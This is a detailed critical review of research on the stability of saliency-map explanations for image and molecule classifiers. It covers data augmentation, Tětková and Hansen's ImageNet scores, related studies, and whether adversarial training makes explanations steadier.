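With straight lines between the points, the average height of the shifted probability curve is (0.99 + 0.965 + 0.925) / 3 = 0.96. For the correlation curve it is (0.70 + 0.30 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.383. The score is 0.383 / 0.96, or about 0.40. Tětková and Hansen take a score below 1 to mean that the explanations are less stable than the predictions, and a score above 1 to mean that they are more stable.

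### Results for the full ResNet50

The paper gives complete scores for one network, the full ResNet50. They are averages over its 391 pictures, with standard errors of at most 0.007. The methods are in order of their stability under rotation:

| Explanation method | Rotation (±18°) | Scaling (0.89 to 1.11) | Translation (±6%) | Brightness (±95) | Hue (±30) | Saturation (±70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
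| Guided Backpropagation | 0.819 | 0.866 | 0.875 | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.994 |
| LRP EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.796 | 0.834 | 0.792 | 0.923 | 1.053 | 1.038 |
| LRP EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.691 | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.662 | 1.006 | 0.972 |
| LRP EpsilonGammaBox | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.532 | 0.632 | 0.856 | 0.832 |
| Deconvolution | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.449 | 0.975 | 1.014 | 0.975 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.209 | 0.229 | 0.327 | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.546 |
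| Gradients | 0.127 | 0.122 | 0.246 | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.354 |
| Input x Gradient | 0.126 | 0.120 | 0.245 | 0.330 | 0.443 | 0.343 |

Of the 48 scores, 42 are below 1. The scores depend heavily on the explanation method. Under rotation, plain gradients score 0.127 and Guided Backpropagation scores 0.819 for the same network and pictures. Tětková and Hansen write that they had not expected so much variation between methods.

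Every method except EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat also does worse under the three geometric alterations than under the three colour changes. That method's brightness score (0.662) is slightly below its geometric scores. Some of the geometric loss comes from interpolation, which can halve the correlation of a very fine-grained map without any change in the network, but interpolation can't explain a score of 0.127.

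The figure of 0.127 may overstate how similar the gradient maps remain after rotation. The correlation is always 1 for the unaltered picture, so the area under the curve includes the slope down from 1 to the next point on either side. Even if the correlation fell to 0 at the smallest rotation in each direction, a range of $k$ steps would give an area of $1/k$, or 0.1 for ten steps. The paper doesn't state the number of steps, but if there were about ten, the gradient maps of a slightly rotated picture would be almost unrelated to those of the original.

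Guided Backpropagation would look excellent if judged only on stability, so Tětková and Hansen also tested faithfulness by pixel flipping. They blacked out up to 20% of the picture and measured how much the probability fell relative to its original value. All three LRP composites scored well on this test and produced fairly stable maps, but Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution scored low. This fits earlier work they cite, which showed that these two methods partly reconstruct the picture and depend little on the network.

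The faithfulness ranking is less settled than the stability ranking. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, repeated the pixel-flipping test on networks that detect defects in barley grains, filling the removed pixels with the picture's mean colour instead of black. Most methods give one score per colour channel, and the experimenter has to merge the three into one score per pixel. For a fungal infection called pink fusarium, the order of the methods depended on how they did this:

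| Explanation method | Faithfulness with the mean of the channels | Faithfulness with their root mean square |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.697 | 0.307 |
| LRP EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.446 | 0.409 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.100 | 0.432 |

The root mean square discards the sign of each score, so the two columns rank pixels by different quantities. Still, someone could use the same experiment to argue either that Guided Backpropagation is unfaithful or that it is the best of the three.

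### The comparison between full and limited augmentation

Tětková and Hansen give no table of scores for the limited ResNet50. They compare it with the full ResNet50 using box plots of $S$, which show the median and spread over pictures for each explanation method. They call the differences under changes in brightness negligible. An appendix has the plots for the other five alterations and a second set that replaces the correlation with the overlap of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels. They report similar tendencies for VGG16 and EfficientNetV2 but show no scores for either. The faithfulness test covers only the full ResNet50, so the study can't show whether the extra augmentation affected how faithful the maps are.

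In their introduction, Tětková and Hansen describe the comparison as one between augmented and non-augmented training data. The training recipes don't match that description. For ResNet50 they started from the recipe that the developers of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, had built up step by step to raise accuracy, as PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision's Latest Primitives* (2021) explains. The command that Tětková and Hansen print for the full version contains all of the following, and they state that the limited version is the same except for TrivialAugment:

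| Augmentation | Full ResNet50 | Limited ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops, resized to a fixed size | yes | yes |
| Random left-right flips | yes | yes |
| Random erasing, for 10% of pictures | yes | yes |
| MixUp and CutMix | yes | yes |
| TrivialAugment Wide | yes | no |

The paper's main text lists only crops, flips and erasing for the limited version. The printed command also includes MixUp and CutMix, so the limited network had more augmentation than the main text lists. None of the three networks had a version trained without augmentation. VGG16 comes closest, since its limited version had only crops and flips according to the paper, so the missing VGG16 scores would be more informative than the ResNet50 plots.

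### What TrivialAugment added

Whether TrivialAugment could have steadied the maps also depends on how much practice it gave the network with the alterations in the test. In PyTorch's code, the Wide setting has 14 operations, including one that leaves the picture alone. It covers four of the six tested alterations:

| Tested alteration | In TrivialAugment Wide | In the limited recipe |
|---|---|---|
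| Brightness | yes, multiplied by 0.01 to 1.99 | no |
| Hue | no | no |
| Saturation | yes, multiplied by 0.01 to 1.99 | no |
| Rotation | yes, up to 135° either way | no |
| Scaling | no | yes, through random crops |
| Translation | yes, up to 32 pixels | yes, through random crops |

The saturation operation is easy to miss because it is named "Color", but in PyTorch's code it calls the function for adjusting saturation.

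Random crops deserve more attention than the paper gives them. The usual random crop, which Müller and Hutter also used on ImageNet, cuts out a region covering 8% to 100% of the picture and resizes it. Cropping to half the area makes everything in the region about 1.4 times as large and moves most of it elsewhere in the frame. Both versions of the network therefore trained on far larger shifts and changes of scale than the test used. Tětková and Hansen acknowledge that cropping amounts to translating and scaling, but say they found no difference between these two alterations and the rest.

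After 600 passes through training data made of cropped pictures, the full ResNet50 still scored only 0.122 under scaling and 0.246 under translation for plain gradients. Extensive training with these alterations clearly didn't make the gradient maps follow them. But without a network trained on uncropped pictures, we can't tell whether the scores would have been even lower without cropping.

This leaves brightness, saturation and rotation as the alterations that only the full version used in training. The two colour changes match the test only loosely, because the test added a constant to the brightness or saturation, while TrivialAugment multiplies it. For example, adding to the brightness of a black pixel turns it grey, but multiplying leaves it black.

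For rotation the operation is the same, but small rotations were rare in training. TrivialAugment chooses rotation for one picture in 14. It then draws one of 31 angles, spaced 4.5 degrees apart from 0 to 135, and a direction. Only four of these angles (4.5, 9, 13.5 and 18 degrees) actually rotate the picture and stay within the tested range. The share of training pictures with such a rotation is therefore

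$$\frac{1}{14}\times\frac{4}{31} \approx 0.9\%$$

Over 600 passes, the network would be trained on a slightly rotated version of each picture five or six times. This is mild augmentation, though it could be enough to make a difference, particularly as the training also included larger rotations. Rotating every training picture by up to 18 degrees would be a much better test of whether training on rotated pictures makes the saliency maps more stable under rotation.

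### What equal scores can mean

A fair test also needs to show that the extra augmentation did its ordinary job of steadying the predictions. The paper reports accuracy only on unaltered pictures:

| Network | Full | Limited |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.28% | 79.89% |
| EfficientNetV2 small | 80.99% | 80.89% |
| VGG16 | 73.43% | 73.49% |

By these figures, TrivialAugment made almost no difference for EfficientNetV2 and VGG16. Tětková and Hansen never compare how robustly the two versions classify rotated or brightened pictures. They give a probability curve only for the full ResNet50, which they also used to set the ranges of the alterations.

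The score can't fill this gap, because it divides the stability of the maps by the stability of the predictions. In the invented dog example, a network trained with less augmentation might have the same map correlations, but its probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as the picture turns. Its average shifted probability would be 0.85 instead of 0.96. The score would rise from 0.40 to 0.45, although the maps are no steadier and the predictions are worse.

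Suppose instead that the two networks get equal scores of 0.40. Then the average correlation must be 0.38 for the network with more augmentation and only 0.34 for the other, so augmentation has improved the maps. In general, if $S$ is the same for both versions,

$$\frac{A(r)_{\text{full}}}{A(r)_{\text{limited}}} = \frac{A(p)_{\text{full}}}{A(p)_{\text{limited}}}$$

for any one picture. Equal scores therefore leave two main possibilities. Either the extra augmentation didn't steady the predictions, in which case the study didn't test whether steadier predictions bring steadier maps, or it did, and the maps improved in the same proportion. A reader might easily take the result to mean that augmentation steadied the predictions and left the maps as they were, but in that case the full version should have scored lower.

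Any gain hidden by the ratio is probably small. Because of how Tětková and Hansen chose the ranges, the average shifted probability of the full ResNet50 should be around 0.95. If the limited version had averaged only 0.85, equal scores would mean that the extra augmentation raised the average correlation under rotation from about 0.70 to 0.78 for Guided Backpropagation and from 0.11 to 0.12 for plain gradients. The ratio could therefore hide a moderate gain for the methods that were already stable, but not a large one for gradients, whose maps were highly unstable in both versions however one calculates the ratio.

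The division also has a more basic problem. Probability, like accuracy, is not on the same scale as correlation, even though both have a maximum of 1. Guided Backpropagation's score of 1.005 under brightness changes means that its correlation fell about as much as the shifted probability did. It would be a stretch to conclude from this that its maps are exactly as reliable as the predictions.

The upward shift also makes predictions seem to hold up better than they do, especially where the network was unsure to begin with. If a network starts with a probability of 0.60 for the right class and drops to zero, the shifted curve ends at 0.40, as if much of the prediction had survived. The correlation curve has no such floor. This may matter for the ResNet50s, because their recipe includes label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain by setting the target for the right class at about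 0.9 instead of 1. Plotting probability and correlation as two separate curves for each version would have avoided all of these problems.

### One training run per version

Training starts from random weights and draws the pictures in random order, so two networks trained by the same recipe end up with different weights. Their saliency maps can therefore differ even when the augmentation is the same. Tětková and Hansen report one trained network for each version. Their standard errors, which are at most 0.007, measure variation between pictures, so they don't show how much the average would change if the network were trained again.

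PyTorch's developers, whose recipe Tětková and Hansen used, had warned that a single run isn't enough to judge a change to a recipe and that three to five runs are standard practice. Müller and Hutter trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet five times without TrivialAugment and five times with it, averaging 77.20% and 78.07% accuracy respectively. The 95% confidence intervals were ±0.32 and ±0.27 points, which implies that individual runs typically differed from the average by roughly 0.3 points. The difference between two single runs would then typically be off by about 0.4 points, as much as the 0.39-point gain that Tětková and Hansen found. Runs may vary less under their longer recipe, but the gain is too small to establish that TrivialAugment improved even the accuracy of their ResNet50.

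Nobody has measured how much the maps vary between runs in this setup, so chance could have hidden a real benefit or harm from augmentation. The two other architectures provide some protection against this, since chance is unlikely to shift all three results in the same direction, but we can't judge how much without their scores. EfficientNetV2 also reached only 81% accuracy, against 84.2% for the published torchvision weights, so its training didn't fully reproduce the original recipe.

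The comparison uses a different set of pictures for each network, 391 for one and 385 for the other, but this is a lesser concern. If both networks were given the same 500 pictures, at least 276 must be in both sets, and the true number is surely much higher because the networks have such similar accuracy. Still, it would have been easy to restrict the comparison to the shared pictures.

### How far the conclusion reaches

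When Tětková and Hansen added TrivialAugment to a ResNet50 recipe that already had crops, flips, erasing, MixUp and CutMix, they saw no clear change in how stable the maps were relative to the predictions. This is some evidence that adding more general-purpose augmentation to an already augmented recipe doesn't help much. It provides very little information about the difference between augmentation and none, or about the effect of heavy training on one specific alteration.

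Even without the comparison, the scores of the full ResNet50 support the broader claim that a network can be trained with about as much ordinary augmentation as developers use in practice and still have gradient maps that change almost completely under a modest rotation. Developers therefore can't rely on augmentation to make such maps trustworthy. Switching from gradients to LRP EpsilonPlusFlat raised the score under rotation from 0.127 to 0.796, far more than any effect of training that the box plots could have hidden.

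### Later work

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the training comparison. Tětková's list of *publications*, which runs to July 2025 and includes a doctoral thesis from October 2024, contains no second attempt. The code is public, but its Ecosyste.ms index page, *robustness-of-explanations*, lists no forks (copies other programmers have made to build on).

The grain study by Tětková and colleagues reused the stability test with the original eight explanation methods and several others. They trained one small convolutional network for pink fusarium and one for "skinned" grains, which have lost part of their husk. Both were about 96% accurate. Geometric alterations again reduced stability the most. For pink fusarium, plain gradients scored 0.863 under brightness changes and 0.364 under rotation, while EpsilonPlusFlat scored 0.914 and 0.704.

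Tětková and colleagues call these results very similar to those on ImageNet and suggest that stability doesn't depend heavily on the kind of data. The methods do rank in a similar order, but their scores aren't comparable because the ranges of the alterations differ so much. A brightness change of 10 was enough to disturb the pink fusarium network, compared with 95 for the ImageNet network. Rotations ran to 40 degrees for pink fusarium but only 8 for skinned grains. The stability tables also seem to contain an error, because three methods as different as LIME, SHAP and plain gradients shouldn't have identical scores, to three decimals, for all six alterations and both defects.

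The grain study trained each network in only one way, so it doesn't compare more augmentation with less. In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues compared training procedures on three image datasets, but they varied adversarial training, not augmentation.

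## Other comparisons of augmentation: medical images, mixed images and molecules

Other researchers have also trained a network with different kinds of augmentation and then examined its explanations. Most checked whether the saliency maps match what experts marked on the image, or how faithful the maps are. Either can improve while the maps remain just as unstable, so each result is evidence only about the property the researchers measured. Only a study of molecules measured stability directly.

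### Molecules written in several ways

Chemists often store a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. The same molecule can be written correctly in many ways, depending on the starting atom. Ethanol is both CCO and OCC. Rewriting a SMILES string is a cleaner test than rotating an image, because rotation requires interpolation and can push parts of the image out of the frame. In *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI*, Hartog, Krüger and colleagues (2024) applied this rewriting to networks that predict whether a compound will cause mutations in the Ames test, a standard laboratory screen.

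An explanation gives each character of the text a score. Hartog and colleagues sorted the scores by atom and computed the cosine distance between the lists $u$ and $v$ for two spellings:

$$d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose the scores for CCO are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so the oxygen matters most. The scores for OCC should then be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a distance of 0 after sorting by atom. If the method instead gives the last character 0.7 whatever atom it stands for, the sorted lists are (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the distance is 0.67.

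Hartog and colleagues trained their networks in two stages. They first trained a transformer on about 1.3 million molecules to translate a spelling of a molecule into its one standard, or canonical, spelling. They then froze the part that processes the input text and trained a small classifier on top of it with 4,759 molecules from the Ames data. They could apply augmentation at either stage.

In the first stage, some networks were trained only on canonical spellings, some only on random ones, and some on the canonical spelling of each molecule plus up to ten random ones. The first and last groups allow a comparison the ImageNet study lacked, between a network trained without augmentation and one trained on exactly the alteration used in the test. For most explanation methods, the distances were about the same in these two groups. They were larger for the networks trained only on random spellings,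 particularly in one of the two transformer designs. However, the classifier, the part of the network that makes the prediction, was trained only on canonical spellings.

The second stage filled that gap for one network. Training its classifier on several spellings per molecule raised accuracy from 69.6% to 73.9%, but Hartog and colleagues saw no obvious change in the distances. They later note an effect on Integrated Gradients and on SHAP, which estimates what each input adds to the output by comparing many subsets of inputs. Results for the other six methods, which all use the transformer's attention weights or outputs, stayed the same. As in the ImageNet study, the comparison network had also been trained with some augmentation, because its text-reading part had already trained on many spellings.

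Networks with random weights gave nearly the same distances as trained ones, which makes the lack of change harder to interpret. Hartog and colleagues suspect that the explanations reflect how the text splits into characters more than anything the network learned, and the distances did vary with the number of carbon atoms. If they are right, no training method could have improved stability much. But distances were larger after training on random spellings alone, which suggests that training has some influence. The study also compares all spellings of a molecule, including those that changed the prediction.

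Hartog and colleagues also looked at structural alerts, fragments of molecules that chemists associate with mutations. With Integrated Gradients, SHAP and one attention method, the atoms in these fragments received about a fifth of the total score. Neither augmentation nor replacing all the weights with random numbers changed this share much. High scores on a known toxic fragment are therefore not good evidence that the network has learned some chemistry, because an untrained network would give much the same scores.

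### Chest X-rays and radiologists' marks

Liu, Karagoz and Meratnia (2025), in *Analyzing the Impact of Data Augmentation on the Explainability*, compared augmentations on chest X-rays labelled COVID-19, viral pneumonia, lung opacity or normal. They trained a DenseNet-121 without augmentation, with flips and mild crops, with TrivialAugment, and with MixUp applied to 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. Every augmentation raised overall accuracy, by 0.90 to 2.05 percentage points, and TrivialAugment raised it most.

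They explained the predictions with SHAP and LIME, and scored each explanation by how much of the diseased area marked by radiologists it highlighted as supporting the diagnosis. Parts of that area highlighted as evidence against the diagnosis lowered the score. With LIME, the average score was close to 0 without augmentation, about 0.4 with either TrivialAugment or flips and crops, and in between with MixUp. With SHAP, TrivialAugment was only slightly better than no augmentation, flips and crops made almost no difference, and MixUp was generally worse.

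These averages cover four X-rays. Since the score for one X-ray can range from −1 to 1, a single X-ray could move the average by as much as 0.5, which is more than the gain from augmentation. The score also doesn't penalize highlights outside the diseased area, so a map that marked the entire chest as supporting evidence would score 1.

Liu and colleagues also tested one aspect of faithfulness by measuring how well LIME's linear model reproduced the network's responses to partly hidden pictures. TrivialAugment improved the fit. Flips and crops worsened it the most, and MixUp worsened it noticeably when applied to all of the training pictures. This test again used four pictures. A poor fit limits what LIME can show but isn't necessarily a fault in the network, which may just combine regions in a way that no weighted sum can express.

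Flips and crops therefore improved agreement with the radiologists but reduced faithfulness, with the same networks and explanation method. Someone who treated both measures as "explainability" could report that augmentation helped or hurt, depending on which they used.

A third test checked whether the explanations changed when the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones, layer by layer. They did for every form of augmentation. The SSIM between the old and new maps fell from 1 to about 0.6 for LIME and to between 0.6 and 0.8 for SHAP. An explanation that ignored the weights would fail this test, but the test doesn't measure how the map responds when the patient moves.

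The networks fine-tuned "without augmentation" were probably pretrained with it, because all the networks started from PyTorch's ImageNet weights, and training on ImageNet usually includes crops and flips. Liu and colleagues varied augmentation only during fine-tuning. They trained every network with the same random seed, which makes the comparison reproducible but doesn't show how much the results would vary with another seed.

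Augmentation may matter more when data are scarce. Thibeau Sutre, Wolterink and colleagues (2023), in *How can data augmentation improve attribution maps for disease subtype explainability*, studied whether saliency maps can show the different patterns of two disease subtypes. The maps showed both subtypes when the data set was large, and simple augmentation made the maps more coherent when the data set was small. Augmentation may therefore help partly by making up for missing data. ImageNet has over a million training pictures, so this benefit would probably be much smaller there.

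### Mixed images

Mixing is the only kind of augmentation for which researchers have reported clear harm. In *Analyzing Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Model Interpretability*, Won, Bae and Kim (2023) trained networks with several mixing methods and measured how well their maps match where people locate the object, how faithful the maps are, and how many concepts a person can recognize inside the network. Overall, they concluded that mixing makes networks less interpretable, especially when done with CutMix or SaliencyMix. SaliencyMix is a version of CutMix that pastes a patch from a part of the picture that stands out.

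A possible cause is the way CutMix assigns labels. Suppose CutMix pastes a patch from a cat photograph over 30% of a dog photograph. The new label is 70% "dog" and 30% "cat", even if the patch shows only the grass behind the cat. To reduce its loss, the network has to treat the grass as evidence of "cat", and its maps for other cat pictures may then highlight grass too. This can't be the whole explanation, because a SaliencyMix patch usually does contain part of the cat, and SaliencyMix was among the worst methods. With either method, the patch can also cover the dog's head while the label remains 70% "dog", which pushes the network towards less obvious evidence of the dog.

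If this is what happens, the network uses the grass and a faithful map should show that, so the lower agreement with people isn't a failure of the explanation method. Won and colleagues' separate test of faithfulness matters because agreement alone can't distinguish an inaccurate map from an accurate map of a network that relies on irrelevant features.

The X-ray results for MixUp only partly support this. MixUp lowered agreement with the radiologists under SHAP but raised it under LIME. However, MixUp doesn't paste patches, and four X-rays are too few to make much of the difference.

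### Different maps for the same picture

Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025), in *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps*, studied how much augmentation changes what a network highlights. They trained an EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and compared its Grad-CAM maps with those of networks trained with one of seven augmentations: affine transformations (such as rotation and shearing), CutMix, colour changes, histogram equalization, elastic distortion, blur and random crops. They trained three networks for each augmentation, using different random seeds. The test images were unaltered, so the study measured differences between networks, not stability, faithfulness or agreement with people.

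All seven augmentations raised accuracy. For each, the median correlation between the maps with and without augmentation was below 0.5, and many pictures had a negative correlation. The maps overlapped less in their highest-scored 5% of pixels than in their highest-scored 20%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities was mostly between 0 and 1. Dorneles and colleagues therefore describe the predictions as close, but that range is wide. If one network is certain of "dog", a divergence of 1 means the other gives "dog" a probability of only 0.37.

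The low correlations may not be an effect of augmentation, because the study has no second network without augmentation to show how much maps differ after ordinary retraining. The augmented networks also trained on 90,000 pictures per pass, the 45,000 originals plus one altered copy of each, while the unaugmented network trained on only the originals. Every network made 30 passes, so the augmented ones took twice as many training steps. Showing the unaugmented network each picture twice per pass would have made the comparison fairer.

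The results give some reason to suspect that retraining explains much of the difference. The maps moved away from the original network's by about the same amount under all seven augmentations, even though blurring a picture and pasting a patch into it teach a network very different things. Dorneles and colleagues found hints that CutMix, affine transformations and colour changes affect similar pictures, but the evidence for such groups is weak. For the average size of the change in a map, the correlation between any two augmentations was between 0.58 and 0.67, so no pair stood out much. Some correlation is inevitable because all seven are compared with the same original network, and a picture for which that network has an unusual map will show a large change every time.

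Dorneles and colleagues also say they labelled each CutMix picture with only the class of the main photograph. Their CutMix networks therefore can't be used to test whether mixed labels help explain Won and colleagues' result.

### Whether any of this conflicts with the ImageNet result

The table shows how each kind of augmentation affects each property. It leaves out the study by Dorneles and colleagues because neither higher nor lower values of their measure are better.

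| Augmentation | Study | Property | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several spellings per molecule | Hartog and colleagues | Stability | Unchanged for most methods |
| | | Agreement with structural alerts | Unchanged |
| Flips and crops | Liu and colleagues | Agreement with radiologists | Helped with LIME, unchanged with SHAP |
| | | Faithfulness (LIME's fit) | Harmed |
| TrivialAugment | Liu and colleagues | Agreement with radiologists | Helped with LIME, slightly with SHAP |
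| | | Faithfulness (LIME's fit) | Helped |
| MixUp | Liu and colleagues | Agreement with radiologists | Helped with LIME, harmed with SHAP |
| | | Faithfulness (LIME's fit) | Harmed when all pictures were mixed |
| Several mixing methods | Won and colleagues | Agreement with people, faithfulness and concepts, taken together | Harmed |
| Simple augmentation, little data | Thibeau Sutre and colleagues | Coherence of maps for disease subtypes | Helped |

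Tětková and Hansen saw no gain in stability from adding TrivialAugment on ImageNet. Only the molecule study also measured stability, and its result agrees with theirs, although its explanations may have depended little on training.

The gains from TrivialAugment on X-rays are in how well the maps agree with radiologists, so they don't contradict a loss of stability. For example, a network trained without augmentation might always rely on a hospital's stamp in the corner of the X-ray. Its maps would highlight the stamp however the patient lies, so they would be stable but disagree completely with the radiologist. After training with augmentation, the network might use the diseased lung instead. Its maps would then agree better with the radiologist, but they might jump from one part of the lung to another with each small rotation.

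It is unknown whether mixing also makes maps less stable. Won and colleagues did not test stability, and Tětková and Hansen's ImageNet comparison couldn't reveal such an effect because both of their ResNet50s were trained with MixUp and CutMix. To find out, someone would have to train the same ResNet50 with and without mixing and compare the stability of the two models' maps on rotated and brightened pictures.

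## Adversarial training and the stability of explanations

Adversarial training amounts to augmentation with the worst small alteration, the one that raises the loss most, instead of a random one. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum runs over all changes $\delta$ that move no colour value by more than $\epsilon$. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the worst picture found. A common limit for colour pictures is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which people hardly notice. Training can only approximate the maximum, which it does in several small steps. Each step moves every colour value in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any value that passes the limit. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test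 pictures that the network still classifies correctly after such a search.

Adversarial training is a good test of whether steadier predictions bring steadier saliency maps, because it can raise robust accuracy from almost nothing to a third or more. However, none of the image studies below tested rotations or brightness changes, so any gain in stability may not carry over to the alterations that Tětková and Hansen used.

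### The view that robust classifiers have robust explanations

Many researchers have expected models with robust predictions to have robust explanations, and vice versa. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that retraining on adversarial images reduces the noise in gradient maps. Conversely, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* that limiting changes in the explanation protects the prediction. More recently, *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) states that robust models tend to produce more stable explanations.

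There is good evidence that adversarial training makes explanations more stable. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, compared naturally and adversarially trained networks on four datasets. They searched for small image alterations that changed the Integrated Gradients map but not the prediction, then measured how similar the maps were before and after. One measure was the overlap between the 100 highest-scored pixels in each map, or 1,000 for the flower photographs. The other was Kendall's correlation, which compares how the two maps order each pair of pixels.

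| Dataset | Overlap, natural | Overlap, adversarial | Kendall, natural | Kendall, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 46.6% | 62.6% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 39.0% | 46.1% | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 54.2% | 68.9% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Flower | 8.1% | 55.9% | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Adversarial training helped on every dataset by both measures, although its objective contains no term for the map.

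*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) also measured the worst case, as the lowest correlation found between the original map and the map of an altered picture with the same prediction. Adversarial training raised this correlation from 0.06 to 0.21 on MNIST, from 0.02 to 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.08 to 0.55 on CelebA, a dataset of celebrities' faces. The paper concluded that the robustness of predictions and the robustness of explanations are strongly correlated.

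Their results for other training methods fit that conclusion less well. On CelebA, a penalty on the size of the input gradient halved their measure of how badly an alteration could mislead the classifier, from 51.1 to 25.3, but the worst-case correlation between maps fell slightly, from 0.08 to 0.06. The estimated chance that a random alteration would seriously change the map became far smaller. A network's maps can therefore be stable under most random alterations even though a deliberate search can still find one that changes them almost completely.

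Chen, Wu and colleagues also worked out why adversarial training gives only partial control over explanations. Suppose one computes Integrated Gradients for the loss, with the original picture $x$ as the baseline and the altered picture $x'$ as the input. By completeness, the scores add up to the change in the loss. The quantity that adversarial training minimizes for each picture is therefore

$$\max_{x'} L(x') = L(x) + \max_{x'} \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')$$

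Training keeps the sum of the scores small, but large individual effects can remain in the network as long as they cancel out. For example, two pixels with scores of 5 and −4.9 contribute 0.1 to the sum, the same as two pixels with scores of 0.05 each.

They proved that this loophole doesn't exist for a network with a single layer. In such a network, the worst alteration moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so no score is negative and limiting the sum also limits each score. In this sense, training for robust predictions and training for robust explanations are the same problem. The proof doesn't apply to networks with more layers.

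### Steadier maps under noise, but a worse stability score

Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training improved one measure of stability and worsened another. For each of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes), they trained one network naturally, one adversarially, and one adversarially with an extra smoothing step. They then compared plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 pictures that all three networks classified correctly.

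On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 4.8% to 54.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5%. It worked much less well on ImageNette, where robust accuracy reached 12.2% and ordinary accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. The step size used in the search for adversarial examples probably contributed. Each step was twice as large as the total change allowed, so it pushed every colour value to one end of its allowed range. Because robust accuracy stayed so low, the ImageNette results provide little evidence about robust classifiers.

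The adversarially trained networks had sparser maps. Bhusal and colleagues measured this with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 if a single pixel has the entire score. For gradients, it rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette. When they added noise that left the prediction unchanged, the SSIM between the old and new maps was higher after adversarial training on all three datasets. Faithfulness stayed about the same or improved in most comparisons.

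The measure that got worse was Relative Output Stability (ROS). Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, introduced it because an explanation should change when the network's behaviour changes. They therefore divide the change in the map by the change in the logits $z$:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{e(x) - e(x')}{e(x)} \right\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert z(x) - z(x') \rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

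The maximum is over slightly altered copies $x'$ with the same predicted class. The division inside the numerator happens pixel by pixel, so it gives each score's change relative to its original value. The constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher value means a less stable explanation.

The table shows ROS for each network, including a second smoothing variant that Bhusal and colleagues tested:

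| Dataset | Explanation method | Natural | Adversarial | Adversarial, Gaussian smoothing | Adversarial, mean smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradients | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 | 12.16 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 | 10.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradients | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.59 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 | 4.60 |
| ImageNette | Gradients | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 | 2.52 |
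| | Integrated Gradients | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 | 5.03 |

Adversarial training made ROS worse in all six rows. Bhusal and colleagues take this to mean that explanations may fluctuate even when the logits change little.

### Does the denominator explain the worse score?

Adversarial training aims to make a network's output change less under small input perturbations, and ROS divides the relative change in the map by that output change. Suppose noise changes a naturally trained network's map by 2.0 in relative terms and its logits by 0.5, giving an ROS of 4. If the same noise changes the map by 1.0 and the logits by 0.2 after adversarial training, ROS rises to 5 even though the map changes half as much.

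On Fashion-MNIST, ROS for gradients rose by 19%. If the logits moved 16% less, that would account for the rise even if the maps were no more or less stable than before. On CIFAR-10, a 9% reduction would be enough. Any larger reduction would mean the maps had become steadier in relative terms. Bhusal and colleagues don't report the numerator and denominator separately, but reductions of this size seem modest for networks whose robust accuracy rose so much.

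ROS also depends on the scale of the logits. Halving every logit leaves the predicted class the same and halves every gradient, so the relative change in the saliency map stays the same. But it also halves the denominator of ROS, so ROS doubles. Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident, which usually goes with smaller logits, so part of the rise in ROS may come from the smaller logits rather than from less stable explanations.

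These percentages assume that the published values are plain ROS scores, but they may be logarithms. Agarwal and colleagues plotted logarithms, although the formula in Bhusal and colleagues' paper doesn't include a logarithm. A plain score of 2.33 on CIFAR-10 would mean that when the logits move by 1, the 3,072 scores in a gradient map change by only about 4% each, which is surprisingly steady for a naturally trained network. If the values are natural logarithms, ROS rose by about 25% on CIFAR-10 but eightfold on Fashion-MNIST. A smaller denominator could easily explain the CIFAR-10 increase, but it would have to be extremely small to explain the increase on Fashion-MNIST.

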